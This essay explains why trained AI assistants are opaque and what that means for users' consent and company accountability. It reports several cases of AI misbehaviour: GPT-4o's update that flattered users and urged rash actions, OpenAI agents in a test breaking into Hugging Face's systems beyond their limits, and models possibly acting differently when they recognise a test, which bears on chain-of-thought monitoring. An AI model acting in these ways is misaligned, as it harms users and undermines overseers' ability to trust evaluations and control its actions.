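# The opacity of trained AI assistants and what it means for users' rights and for accountability

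## How a trained assistant differs from a programmed one

An AI assistant is software that answers requests in ordinary language and may also act for the user, such as by searching the web or filling in a booking form. The best-known examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. All three run on language models, which are very large mathematical functions that continue a piece of text. A language model's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers, so a company can sell an assistant whose behaviour its own engineers cannot fully explain. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this wrongs users and about who should answer for what the assistants do.

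Older assistants worked differently, and the contrast makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### Assistants with a script

Until at least the early 2020s, Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant mostly spoke lines that people had written. For Post45's *the programming era* (2023), a historian of the arts interviewed dozens of these writers. Some had been novelists, playwrights or improvisers, and held job titles such as "personality designer". They wrote nearly every reply word for word, and the software filled in a variable or two, such as the user's name, the time of day or a sentence from Wikipedia. People also wrote Siri's jokes. According to Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)*, a user who asked for one might hear "The past, present, and future walked into a bar. It was tense."

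The companies used scripts for both technical and legal reasons. Software that composed its own sentences was still erratic, and Post45 reports that company lawyers worried the public or a court might treat the voice as a spokesperson for the firm.

Programmed assistants handled requests using a scheme that engineers call slots and intents. An intent is one thing the assistant can do, and the slots are the details it needs before doing it. Zachary Tellman of Microsoft Research gave the example of a pizza order in ACM Queue in 2023. The software matches "Order me a medium pizza with pepperoni and mushrooms" to the pizza intent, picks out the size and toppings, and passes them to an ordinary function that places the order.

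Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* is a guide for developers who add abilities, called skills, to Alexa. The designer names the intents and writes the phrases a user is likely to say for each one. Examples for a trip-planning intent in Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* include "i want to visit portland" and "i'm driving to portland to go hiking". The designer also decides which slots the user must fill, writes the question Alexa asks when one is empty, sets rules for rejecting bad values, and chooses whether Alexa must ask for confirmation before going ahead. All of this is in a text file that the developer can open and edit. Amazon allows at most 250 intents per skill, so one person could read the whole file.

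People combine ideas freely when they talk, but developers of a slots-and-intents system have to list every combination they want it to support. Tellman complained in the same ACM Queue article that this leaves conversational agents narrow and easily confused. He still wanted developers to put the working logic in code wherever possible, because code keeps a system's behaviour "principled, predictable, and easy to change".

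Scripted assistants were not fully transparent, though, because the software that interpreted the user's words was already machine-learned. A designer could know every reply Siri might give and still not know which one a particular sentence would trigger. An essay in Post45 gives an example from early 2020. Told "I'm going to be giving a talk weather about you", Siri gave the local forecast. When "weather" was moved to the end of the sentence, Siri introduced itself. One keyword had apparently outranked the other, and then, "for some reason", the ranking flipped. But however odd the choice of reply, it could still be traced to a scripted line and the person who wrote it.

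### How a company trains an assistant

A language model consists of a fixed calculation and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the calculation uses. With different weights, the same program writes different text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 550 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 17,400 years. Only 55 billion take part in computing any one token (a word or piece of a word), because the model is a "mixture of experts". *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a router in such a model picks a few of its many subnetworks for each token. Anyone may download an open model's weights, but no weight has a label such as "hotels" to show what it relates to.

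The weights start out random, and the output is gibberish at first. Training then adjusts the weights in stages, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes in order.

Pretraining comes first, and it consists of prediction. Engineers collect text, mostly from the web and often trillions of tokens of it, and a training program feeds it through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the phrase "Someone opened the...", where the model has to judge whether "door" or "chair" is the likelier continuation. The program tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

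L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that came next in the text, the k tokens before it are the context, Θ stands for all the weights, and P is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the next token is "door" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. Weights that gave "door" a probability of 0.6 would score about −0.5, which is better, so the program shifts the weights very slightly in that direction. Then it moves on to the next piece of text. For a large commercial model, this can go on for months.

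At this stage, nobody labels the text or gives the model a goal. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it isn't trained for any particular task. Given a request for a hotel, it might produce an answer or more requests for hotels, since web forums contain plenty of both.

In fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant responds well to a user's request. People write some of the examples and larger language models write others. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now a good assistant's answer, and the model learns the format, the tone and a persona from it. Models also learn at this stage to call outside tools such as a search engine.

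In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one request, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and the training program changes the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. For ordinary conversation, the scoring usually starts with people who judge which answers are good and which are bad. Because people cannot score every answer, engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. Some companies have a model do part of the judging against a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

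People write things down during training, such as the principles and the instructions to the judges, but none of these becomes a rule in the finished model. They affect the scores, which affect the weights, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned high scores, sometimes including tendencies nobody intended.

Actual training recipes have more stages than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model trained in six stages. Two of the extra stages extend pretraining, and a third, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

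The last ingredient, the system prompt, involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. It is a text that the provider's software puts at the start of each conversation, and it might give the assistant a name, list the tools it can call and rule out certain subjects. Users do not normally see it, but somebody wrote it in plain language, which makes it the nearest thing a modern assistant has to a script. It is less reliable than a script, however, because an instruction to ask for the check-in date only makes the question very likely, whereas a programmer's code would produce it every time.

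### One request, both ways

Take a user who asks: "find me a hotel in Lisbon under 120 euros".

A tutorial from the training company Pluralsight describes a hotel bot built in Lex, Amazon's tool for building chatbots. Its BookHotel intent has four slots: location, check-in date, number of nights and room type. When a user asks for a hotel "for three nights in Dallas", the bot fills two of the slots and asks for the check-in date. It isn't set up for a request for a hotel in Lisbon for at most 120 euros, because the location slot expects a US city and there is no slot for price. A designer would have to extend the location slot to foreign cities, add a price slot and write sample phrases that use it. Otherwise, the bot will probably ignore the price limit and carry on. Anyone who opens the bot's file can quickly see that the price slot is missing and that the location slot covers only US cities.

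Once the slots are full, ordinary code takes over, and it can be very simple. For example, alexcasalboni's program *Amazon Lex fulfillment function* checks whether the intent is BookHotel and, if it is, runs a function named book_hotel. Similar lines could filter hotels by price or sort the results by distance, guest ratings or the commission each hotel pays.

A language-model assistant starts from a single text containing the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the user asks for a hotel in Lisbon for at most 120 euros, some of the tokens spell out a call to a hotel search with that city and price limit. No designer had to foresee the price limit. A request for somewhere that an elderly aunt can reach without stairs would also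 have worked, more or less. If the search returns forty hotels, the model might then write a reply that recommends three of them and describes the first as the best value.

| Step | Scripted assistant | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | The designer can read the intents, slots and sample phrases, though not a rule for doubtful matches | The provider can read the system prompt and the conversation; the user normally sees only the conversation |
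| Searching | The developer can read the code that builds the query | The provider can read the search call in its logs, and so can the user if the app displays it |
| Choosing three hotels | The developer can read the line that filters and sorts | Whoever has the weights can read every number in the calculation, but it contains no sorting rule to read |
| Replying | The designer can read the template before any user hears it | The user and the provider can read the reply once it exists |

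The two kinds of assistant differ most in how they choose the three hotels. Suppose the user suspects that the choice favours hotels that pay commission. With the scripted bot, an employee can settle the question by opening a file, and so could an auditor or a court with the power to demand it. With the trained assistant, there are more places to look. The system prompt might contain an instruction to favour partner hotels, which anyone with access would spot. The search service might have ranked those hotels first. Or the bias might be in the weights, because the people who judged answers during training preferred replies that named familiar chains, or because the pretraining text was full of praise for those chains. An engineer cannot find a bias in the weights by reading them. She would have to send the assistant hundreds of hotel requests and compare the answers, which could reveal a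 pattern but not explain it.

Engineers have all of an assistant's files and still find no rule in them that explains its behavior. Outsiders are even worse off, because companies seldom publish every element of their training, which van Duijn and colleagues attribute to the companies' wish to keep a competitive edge.

### The argument from training to unaccountability

Observers have drawn ethical conclusions from this. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) makes a practical one: engineers do not fully know what training has produced, and nobody can repair a technology that they do not understand. A more ambitious argument concerns the rights of users and the duties of companies. It speaks of an assistant's goals, and the word needs only a thin sense here, namely whatever the assistant's behaviour tends towards across many situations, such as low prices or answers that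 please a judge. Gabriel and colleagues are similarly modest when they call assistants agents, since they make no claim that assistants have beliefs or desires. The argument goes like this:

1. An assistant's goals come from training, and nobody wrote them.
2. So neither the users nor the designers can read them off.
3. A user who cannot know the goals can neither consent to them nor contest them.
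4. Nobody can hold a company to account for conduct that the company cannot explain.

The conclusions about users and about companies both start from the claim that nobody can read the assistant's goals, but neither depends on the other. Someone could agree that the traveller to Lisbon doesn't know the assistant's goals and still think the company should pay if it books the wrong hotel. The conclusion about users also assumes that consent to a service requires knowing its goals and not just its likely results, and the one about companies assumes that a company must be able to explain an outcome before it can owe anyone anything for it.

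Nobody wrote a trained assistant's behaviors, so probably nobody can read them off. It doesn't follow that nobody can find them out, because people often learn things that aren't written down. Regular guests at a hotel, for example, know which night porter will let them in late, though no document lists it.

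## Three kinds of opacity

A traveller who suspects that her AI assistant favours hotels that pay commission may have trouble finding out for three reasons. The company may be keeping the answer from her, she may have the answer but lack the training to understand it, or the answer may exist only as billions of numbers that no person can follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scores, search engines and other systems that classify and rank.

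Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company or a state withholds information, and disclosure solves the problem. Opacity that comes from a lack of technical knowledge can remain after disclosure, because someone who can't read code won't understand a published program. Education can help, as can someone who knows how to program. Inherent opacity remains even when a skilled reader has all the information. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between machine learning and human thought. A training program adjusts an enormous number of quantities together, and none of them has to mean anything, while a person can hold only a few things in mind and wants each to have a meaning. Research might reduce this mismatch, but publishing more files wouldn't.

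### Opaque to whom, and when

Burrell never defined opacity itself, as *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out. The usual definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) about simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque when the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

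Defined this way, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, and it can end. The sorting rule in a scripted hotel bot may be opaque to a guest but become clear once someone shows her the file. Opacity can also grow. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that when organisations build language models into administration and design, the models will displace steps that people could survey.

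Humphreys leaves open which elements are relevant. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. The traveller needs to know whether commission affected the ranking, but little else about the calculation. An engineer who wants to predict how the assistant will treat unfamiliar requests needs to know far more. The standard is also very strict, because ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque to someone. Most things are therefore opaque to most people, including their own central heating. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves, and partial opacity is more useful for comparing assistants.

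### Two users and a developer

Burrell's forms affect the user of a closed assistant, the user of one that anyone can download, and the developer in different ways.

| Who is asking | Secrecy (remedy: disclosure) | Lack of technical knowledge (remedy: education) | Inherent opacity (remedy: research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed assistant with a hidden system prompt | The provider withholds the prompt, the weights and much about the training | Hardly matters for the prompt, matters a great deal for the rest | Present, but outsiders cannot study the weights |
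| User of an open-weight assistant | Covers only what the developer did not release, which may include the training data | The main obstacle for most people | Present, and outsiders can study the weights |
| Developer with the data, the code and the weights | None | None, if it employs the right engineers | Present |

The hidden system prompt is a clear case of secrecy, because the traveller could read it in a minute if the provider published it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls such cases "shallow opacity". His example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out why. But publishing the prompt would not reveal a bias in the weights.

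Secrecy isn't always purely commercial. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company hid this text from users of an early reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI wanted to avoid pressure to supervise the text, because a model whose reasoning is scored in training has an incentive to leave incriminating ideas out of it. Engineers would then lose one of their better ways of monitoring the model. In a footnote, he adds a secondary reason, that hiding the text stops rivals from training their own models on it. Hiding the text served both purposes, so outsiders can't check how much each one mattered. Still, if his account is right, OpenAI hid the reasoning from users partly so that engineers could keep using it to monitor the model.

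A user can run an open-weight assistant, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and write its system prompt herself. Most people lack the skill, and also the money, to do this. At one byte each, Nemotron's 550 billion weights would fill about 550 gigabytes, far more memory than a laptop has. Burrell's scheme has no obvious place for someone who has the skill but can't afford the machine. Education, or an expert friend with a large computer, would get the user as far as running the model and recording everything that happens inside it.

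She would then have too much to look at. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau calls this "an embarrassment of data". He says neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons in a mouse, while he can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. The hard part is working out what the signals represent. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes a similar difficulty with water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

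*The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by someone who isn't a full-time researcher, distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a language model a black box. One is that nobody can look inside, but this is true only for outsiders to a closed model. The other is that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Henry compares this to research on a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

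A developer that holds the data, the code and the weights faces only inherent opacity. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person may not know about a system: its algorithm, the code that implements it, and what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* summarises these as functional, structural and run opacity. The developer of a hotel-finding assistant knows the code, because its engineers wrote it, and it knows the training algorithm. It can also record a run, down to each number behind the reply about Lisbon. But it doesn't know the algorithm that training produced, meaning a general account of how the weights turn requests into recommendations.

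### Size or training?

Søgaard divides this remaining ignorance into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. He tests five possible causes of each: size, continuous values, nonlinear calculations, internal variables with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. For each property, he takes a small model that everyone finds easy to follow, adds the property, and checks whether people can still follow the model.

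Only size made models inference-opaque. A small decision tree, which is a nest of if-then rules, is easy to read, but no one can read one with millions of rules. Nonlinear calculations didn't make models inference-opaque, because simple tax systems are nonlinear and people cope with them. Only batch training made models training-opaque, whatever their size. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have nudged each weight, and the order of the examples can affect the result but engineers don't normally record it.

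This is a problem for the argument that nobody can read an assistant's goals because nobody wrote them. If Søgaard is right, a hand-written program with billions of rules would be just as hard to follow, and Amazon's limit of 250 intents did as much to keep an Alexa skill readable as a person typing it did. Each rule in the hand-written program would still have an author who might remember the reason for it. Søgaard admits he has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. But he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, and he lists large learning systems other than neural networks that have the same combination of properties. He concludes that nothing about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them.

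### How deep it goes

Developers say openly that they do not fully understand their models. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one simple adjustment step with a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, he writes, but as in neuroscience, the working of the whole "evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and their results become harder to interpret as the models improve. He also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations is unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

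VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, collected similar remarks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than the makers of ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it." They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman's remark is weaker evidence, because it concerns what capable AI will do to the world, which someone could fail to foresee even if they understood the machine perfectly.

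A company has little to gain from telling customers that it doesn't understand its product, which is a reason to believe these admissions. But they can also be convenient. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, complains that people who describe a system's effects as unforeseeable are apologising in advance for its failures. A company can also know a good deal about a system without understanding it *fully*, as Pachocki's own essay shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki reports that the agents obeyed a ban on tricking people into giving them access but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it made that a priority. So the company's engineers know roughly which lessons the models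 learned, and they can steer the next round of training.

Kroll, a computer scientist, generalizes from this kind of partial knowledge to argue that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people can understand a system without following its mechanism. They can ask what its designers wanted, which compromises they made and which tests it passed, and they can study its inputs, outputs and effects. Every company that releases a system has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and others can ask for the reasons. If the company had none, because it simply applied machine learning to some data and hoped for the best, Kroll calls that malpractice. He thinks policy should not accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable.

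Kroll's argument applies to assistants because a developer knows, or could have recorded, what text it collected, what its judges rewarded and how the model scored in tests. The developer also chose to sell a very large model for booking hotels, when a scripted bot could have handled many of the bookings. Inherent opacity is in that sense a choice, even though the developer can't remove it from the model it chose.

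Kroll's argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' purposes to the system's behaviour. His examples include credit scoring and advertising, where the purpose is narrow and a company can check whether the system achieves it. A language-model assistant accepts nearly any request. Its developer can state the intended goal but has to run tests to find out whether the assistant's behaviour tends towards it, and nobody tests every kind of request. Kroll gives good reasons to blame developers for some of their ignorance, but he doesn't show that they could eliminate all of it.

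Some philosophers think part of this opacity is permanent. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, reports that Florian Boge thinks opacity about training is often accidental and can be reduced, but opacity about how a network represents what it has learned cannot. Søgaard takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks training-opacity is harder to reduce, because explaining how a network acquired its weights would take its entire training history. He thinks researchers can reduce inference-opacity by building smaller models that imitate the large one. These are easier to understand because they leave so much out, like a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*.

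Boge and Søgaard disagree partly because they mean different things by "training". Boge means things like data preparation and settings, which a careful company can write down, while Søgaard means the influence of individual examples on individual weights. But they do disagree about what a finished network has learned, and I don't think either view has been proved. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, is closer to Boge, holding that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people looking at it. On the other side, *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. Researchers who study the insides of networks also disagree about how much they will ever understand. Even Humphreys, who introduced the idea of essential opacity, allowed that new mathematics could remove some of the opacity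 of simulations. "Impossible for a person to know" may therefore mean impossible with the methods available at the time.

Müller makes the strongest claim of permanence. He reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases in which experts could not remove the opacity even with their best efforts. His example is a collection of personal data. Nobody can know everything it might reveal, because someone may later invent a better method of analysis or combine it with another collection. Researchers have already re-identified people in databases that their owners thought were safe to publish. Müller does not apply the term to the goals of language models, and it fits only one kind of question about them, which is what an assistant might ever do, given any request, tool or other software it meets. No developer can answer that, because nobody can list the situations in advance.

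The traveller's question is much smaller, and the developer could answer it with a batch of trial requests, without understanding the model's weights. If it sent the assistant 400 typical hotel requests, drawn at random, it could estimate the share of replies that put a partner hotel first, with the usual 95 per cent margin of error of at most 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about five percentage points. The estimate would be reliable only if the assistant responded to test requests as it does to real ones. The physicist Barak Shoshany, whose talk Henry describes, warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

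## How training gives an assistant goals nobody wrote

Suppose a developer sends its assistant 400 hotel requests and finds partner hotels at the top of the results far more often than price or location would explain. The cause might be an instruction, a habit or a goal, which here means only an outcome that the assistant's conduct tends towards across varied situations. The developer needs to know which it is to predict how the assistant will handle a request that nobody has tried. A trained goal is a goal that training produced, whether or not the developer intended it.

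### Goals, habits and instructions

An experiment with a video game shows why the definition mentions varied situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program that researchers trained to collect a coin at the end of a level. They rewarded it only when it got the coin, so the reward matched what they wanted. When they moved the coin, the program avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

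During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same score. The researchers learned which of the two the program was doing only by building levels where the coin was somewhere else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected similar cases from several kinds of learning system and stressed that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification, where the reward itself is faulty. A company that wrote perfect instructions for its judges would avoid misspecification but could still end up with an assistant that pursues a goal the company didn't intend.

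*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) starts from behaviour, using the example of a program that kept skilfully gathering keys after most were no longer useful for opening boxes. It then adopts a stricter definition of goals, based on what the system represents internally. The behavioural definition suits commercial assistants better, because outsiders can apply it without access to the weights, but behaviour can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether a language model could reach a target square on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. Changes that didn't affect the difficulty had little effect on its performance, but it did worse on harder grids and when irrelevant objects looked like targets. A model that misses the target may be pursuing something else, or it may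 just be bad at navigating. Similarly, an assistant that keeps overlooking a cheap hotel may just be bad at searching.

A habit is a way of acting that continues whether or not it achieves anything. The best-studied habits in language models are verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurring expressions with only a weak link to what the conversation needs. One can tell a habit from a goal by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the assistant finds another. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon says that she refuses to stay with the partner chain. An assistant with a habit of naming the chain might name it again, or drop it and list whatever option comes next. An assistant whose conduct tended towards a partner booking would steer her towards one by another route, perhaps by praising a second partner or finding fault with the independent hotel across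 the road.

An engineer can delete an instruction from the system prompt, and its effect should stop with the next conversation, but a trained goal or habit remains because it is in the weights.

The traveller wants a decent room for under 120 euros. The company that trains the assistant intends it to pursue a goal, which may differ from hers. If the company wants partner hotels listed first and trains the assistant accordingly, the trained goal matches the intended one, and the traveller's complaint is about a business decision that somebody could disclose. If the company wants the best room for her but the assistant favours big chains anyway, the assistant has learned a goal the company didn't intend, as in the coin problem. The traveller can't tell from the reply on her screen which of these has happened.

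### Whether a language model can have goals

One objection is that a language model has no goals, so there are none for users to be unaware of. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model given a description of a helpful assistant simply continues the text as such a character would. The character may seem to want things, just as a character in a play does.

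Shanahan and his co-authors think improvised theatre is a closer comparison than a scripted play, because the model doesn't settle on a part in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the assistant to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The assistant names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the assistant may name a different object that fits just as well. Each answer had only narrowed the range of possible objects, and the assistant had never settled on one. They believe the same is true of the assistant's character. In their view, the model has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and a user who coaxes threats out of it has not exposed its true self, because it is "role-play all the way down".

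Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have been pretrained but have not had reinforcement learning. They say it is unclear how well the role-play comparison holds after reinforcement learning, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all had. They also warn that role-play does real damage once the assistant can send email or reach a bank account, and that someone who has lost money to it will hardly care that it was only playing a part. In a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan still denies that such an agent has needs or desires, even a desire to help the user, but accepts that in a narrow context there is little difference between playing a role and the real thing.

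Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires when its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by its having them. On this view, its desires are the goals its actions promote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that for interpretationists a pattern in a system's overall behaviour can be enough for it to have intentions, without consciousness or any particular inner state.

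Even by this standard, language models are a doubtful case. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the most serious problem is instability. A slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as using many means towards one end. They consider two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in a poem from an earlier session. Or the varied behaviour might serve a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user. They leave the question open, and add reasons for doubt that apply to assistants with tools. Such an assistant takes its objective from the user's prompt and starts each session with no memory. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the system prompt and the user also shape its behaviour all at once, with no clear ranking among them.

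David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, holds a view close to the idea of one agent per conversation. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation seminar talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the things people talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires" and says each is bound to the memory of a conversation.

Some evidence suggests that a model's choice of goals is steady across conversations. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) let five models choose which goals to pursue in a learning task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly. Each model had its own pattern, which hardly varied between runs. Telling a model to adopt a persona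 made it behave only slightly more like a person. This was one laboratory task, and nobody knows whether hotel recommendations are as steady, but the result counts against the view that a model's conduct depends entirely on the role it is playing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, accept much of the role-play account but still speak of the assistant's goals. *The Persona Selection Model* compares the model to an author and the assistant to one of its characters. Pretraining teaches the model to write many characters, and later training refines one of them. The researchers think it may be a mistake to credit the model with goals, but that it makes sense to discuss the character's goals, as readers of a novel do, because those goals help predict what the character will do next.

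Marks and colleagues also consider goals that belong to no character. If a company trained an assistant to keep users talking, the model might learn to try one character after another until it found one that a particular user liked. No single character would want to hold the user's attention, but the assistant as a whole would tend to do so. This is a thought experiment, and they are unsure whether it happens in practice. In an actual test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose its task. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water, and the text broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It was completing the user's message, so the assistant's character wasn't speaking. Over 50 variations, the base model from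 which Anthropic had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near even odds. Training seems to have left a preference that affects what the model writes even outside the assistant's lines, though they don't think observations like this settle where the preference lies.

The objection does not defeat the argument about users and companies, because the argument doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. If an assistant steers people towards expensive hotels in situation after situation, travellers pay too much whether or not anything inside the model wants that outcome. But the argument can't assume a hidden agenda, a single real purpose that the right question would expose. An assistant may tend towards different outcomes with different users, in different languages or under different system prompts, so any claim about its trained goal needs to include the situations in which somebody checked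 it.

### The update that flattered

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was supposed to make the assistant's personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the assistant became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many users found the flattery so excessive that they called the model unusable.

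A few days later, OpenAI gave a longer explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

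A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the total score of an answer is

R = (1 − s) × M + s × T

where M is the score from the main signal, T is the score from the thumbs and s is the share given to the thumbs. A frank answer gets M = 0.8 and T = 0.4. A flattering one gets M = 0.6 and T = 0.9. If the thumbs count for 15 per cent, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to about 0.65, and training makes frankness more frequent. If they count for 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more frequent. The balance tips at s = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Two separate changes that each raised the share by 15 points would look harmless when engineers tested them one at a time, and together they would reverse the result. OpenAI describes something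 similar, since each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

Before release, the company's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally gave good results, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's own specialists who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and other teams were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers gave the good results more weight than the vague unease of experienced testers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

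OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday, rather than repair the faulty weights, it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

Nobody had written flattery down as an aim, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the trained goal came from the new reward and how much it counted, and people chose both.

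Flattery also looks more like a goal than a habit. OpenAI writes that the model "aimed to please the user", and the conduct it lists is varied. Compliments, support for a grievance and encouragement of a rash plan might all earn a thumbs-up. But a model with a simple habit of agreeing would also have agreed with the doubts, the anger and the plan. Testing the model on users who dislike being agreed with, such as a novelist who wants a harsh reading of a draft, could separate the two explanations by showing whether it pleased them by being harsh. OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and it hedges its account of the cause with phrases like "early assessment" and "likely". The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has better information than anyone else, but the company is diagnosing its own mistake.

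Users didn't all want the same thing from GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that it lacked the manner of GPT-4o, which they had become attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes how Sam Altman promptly restored the older model for paying customers. These users missed the more balanced version of GPT-4o, not the April update, but a company that sets out to serve "the user's goal" still has to decide which users it means.

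### The goblins

The second case is sillier, but better documented. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's replies asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The models were using the creatures in metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

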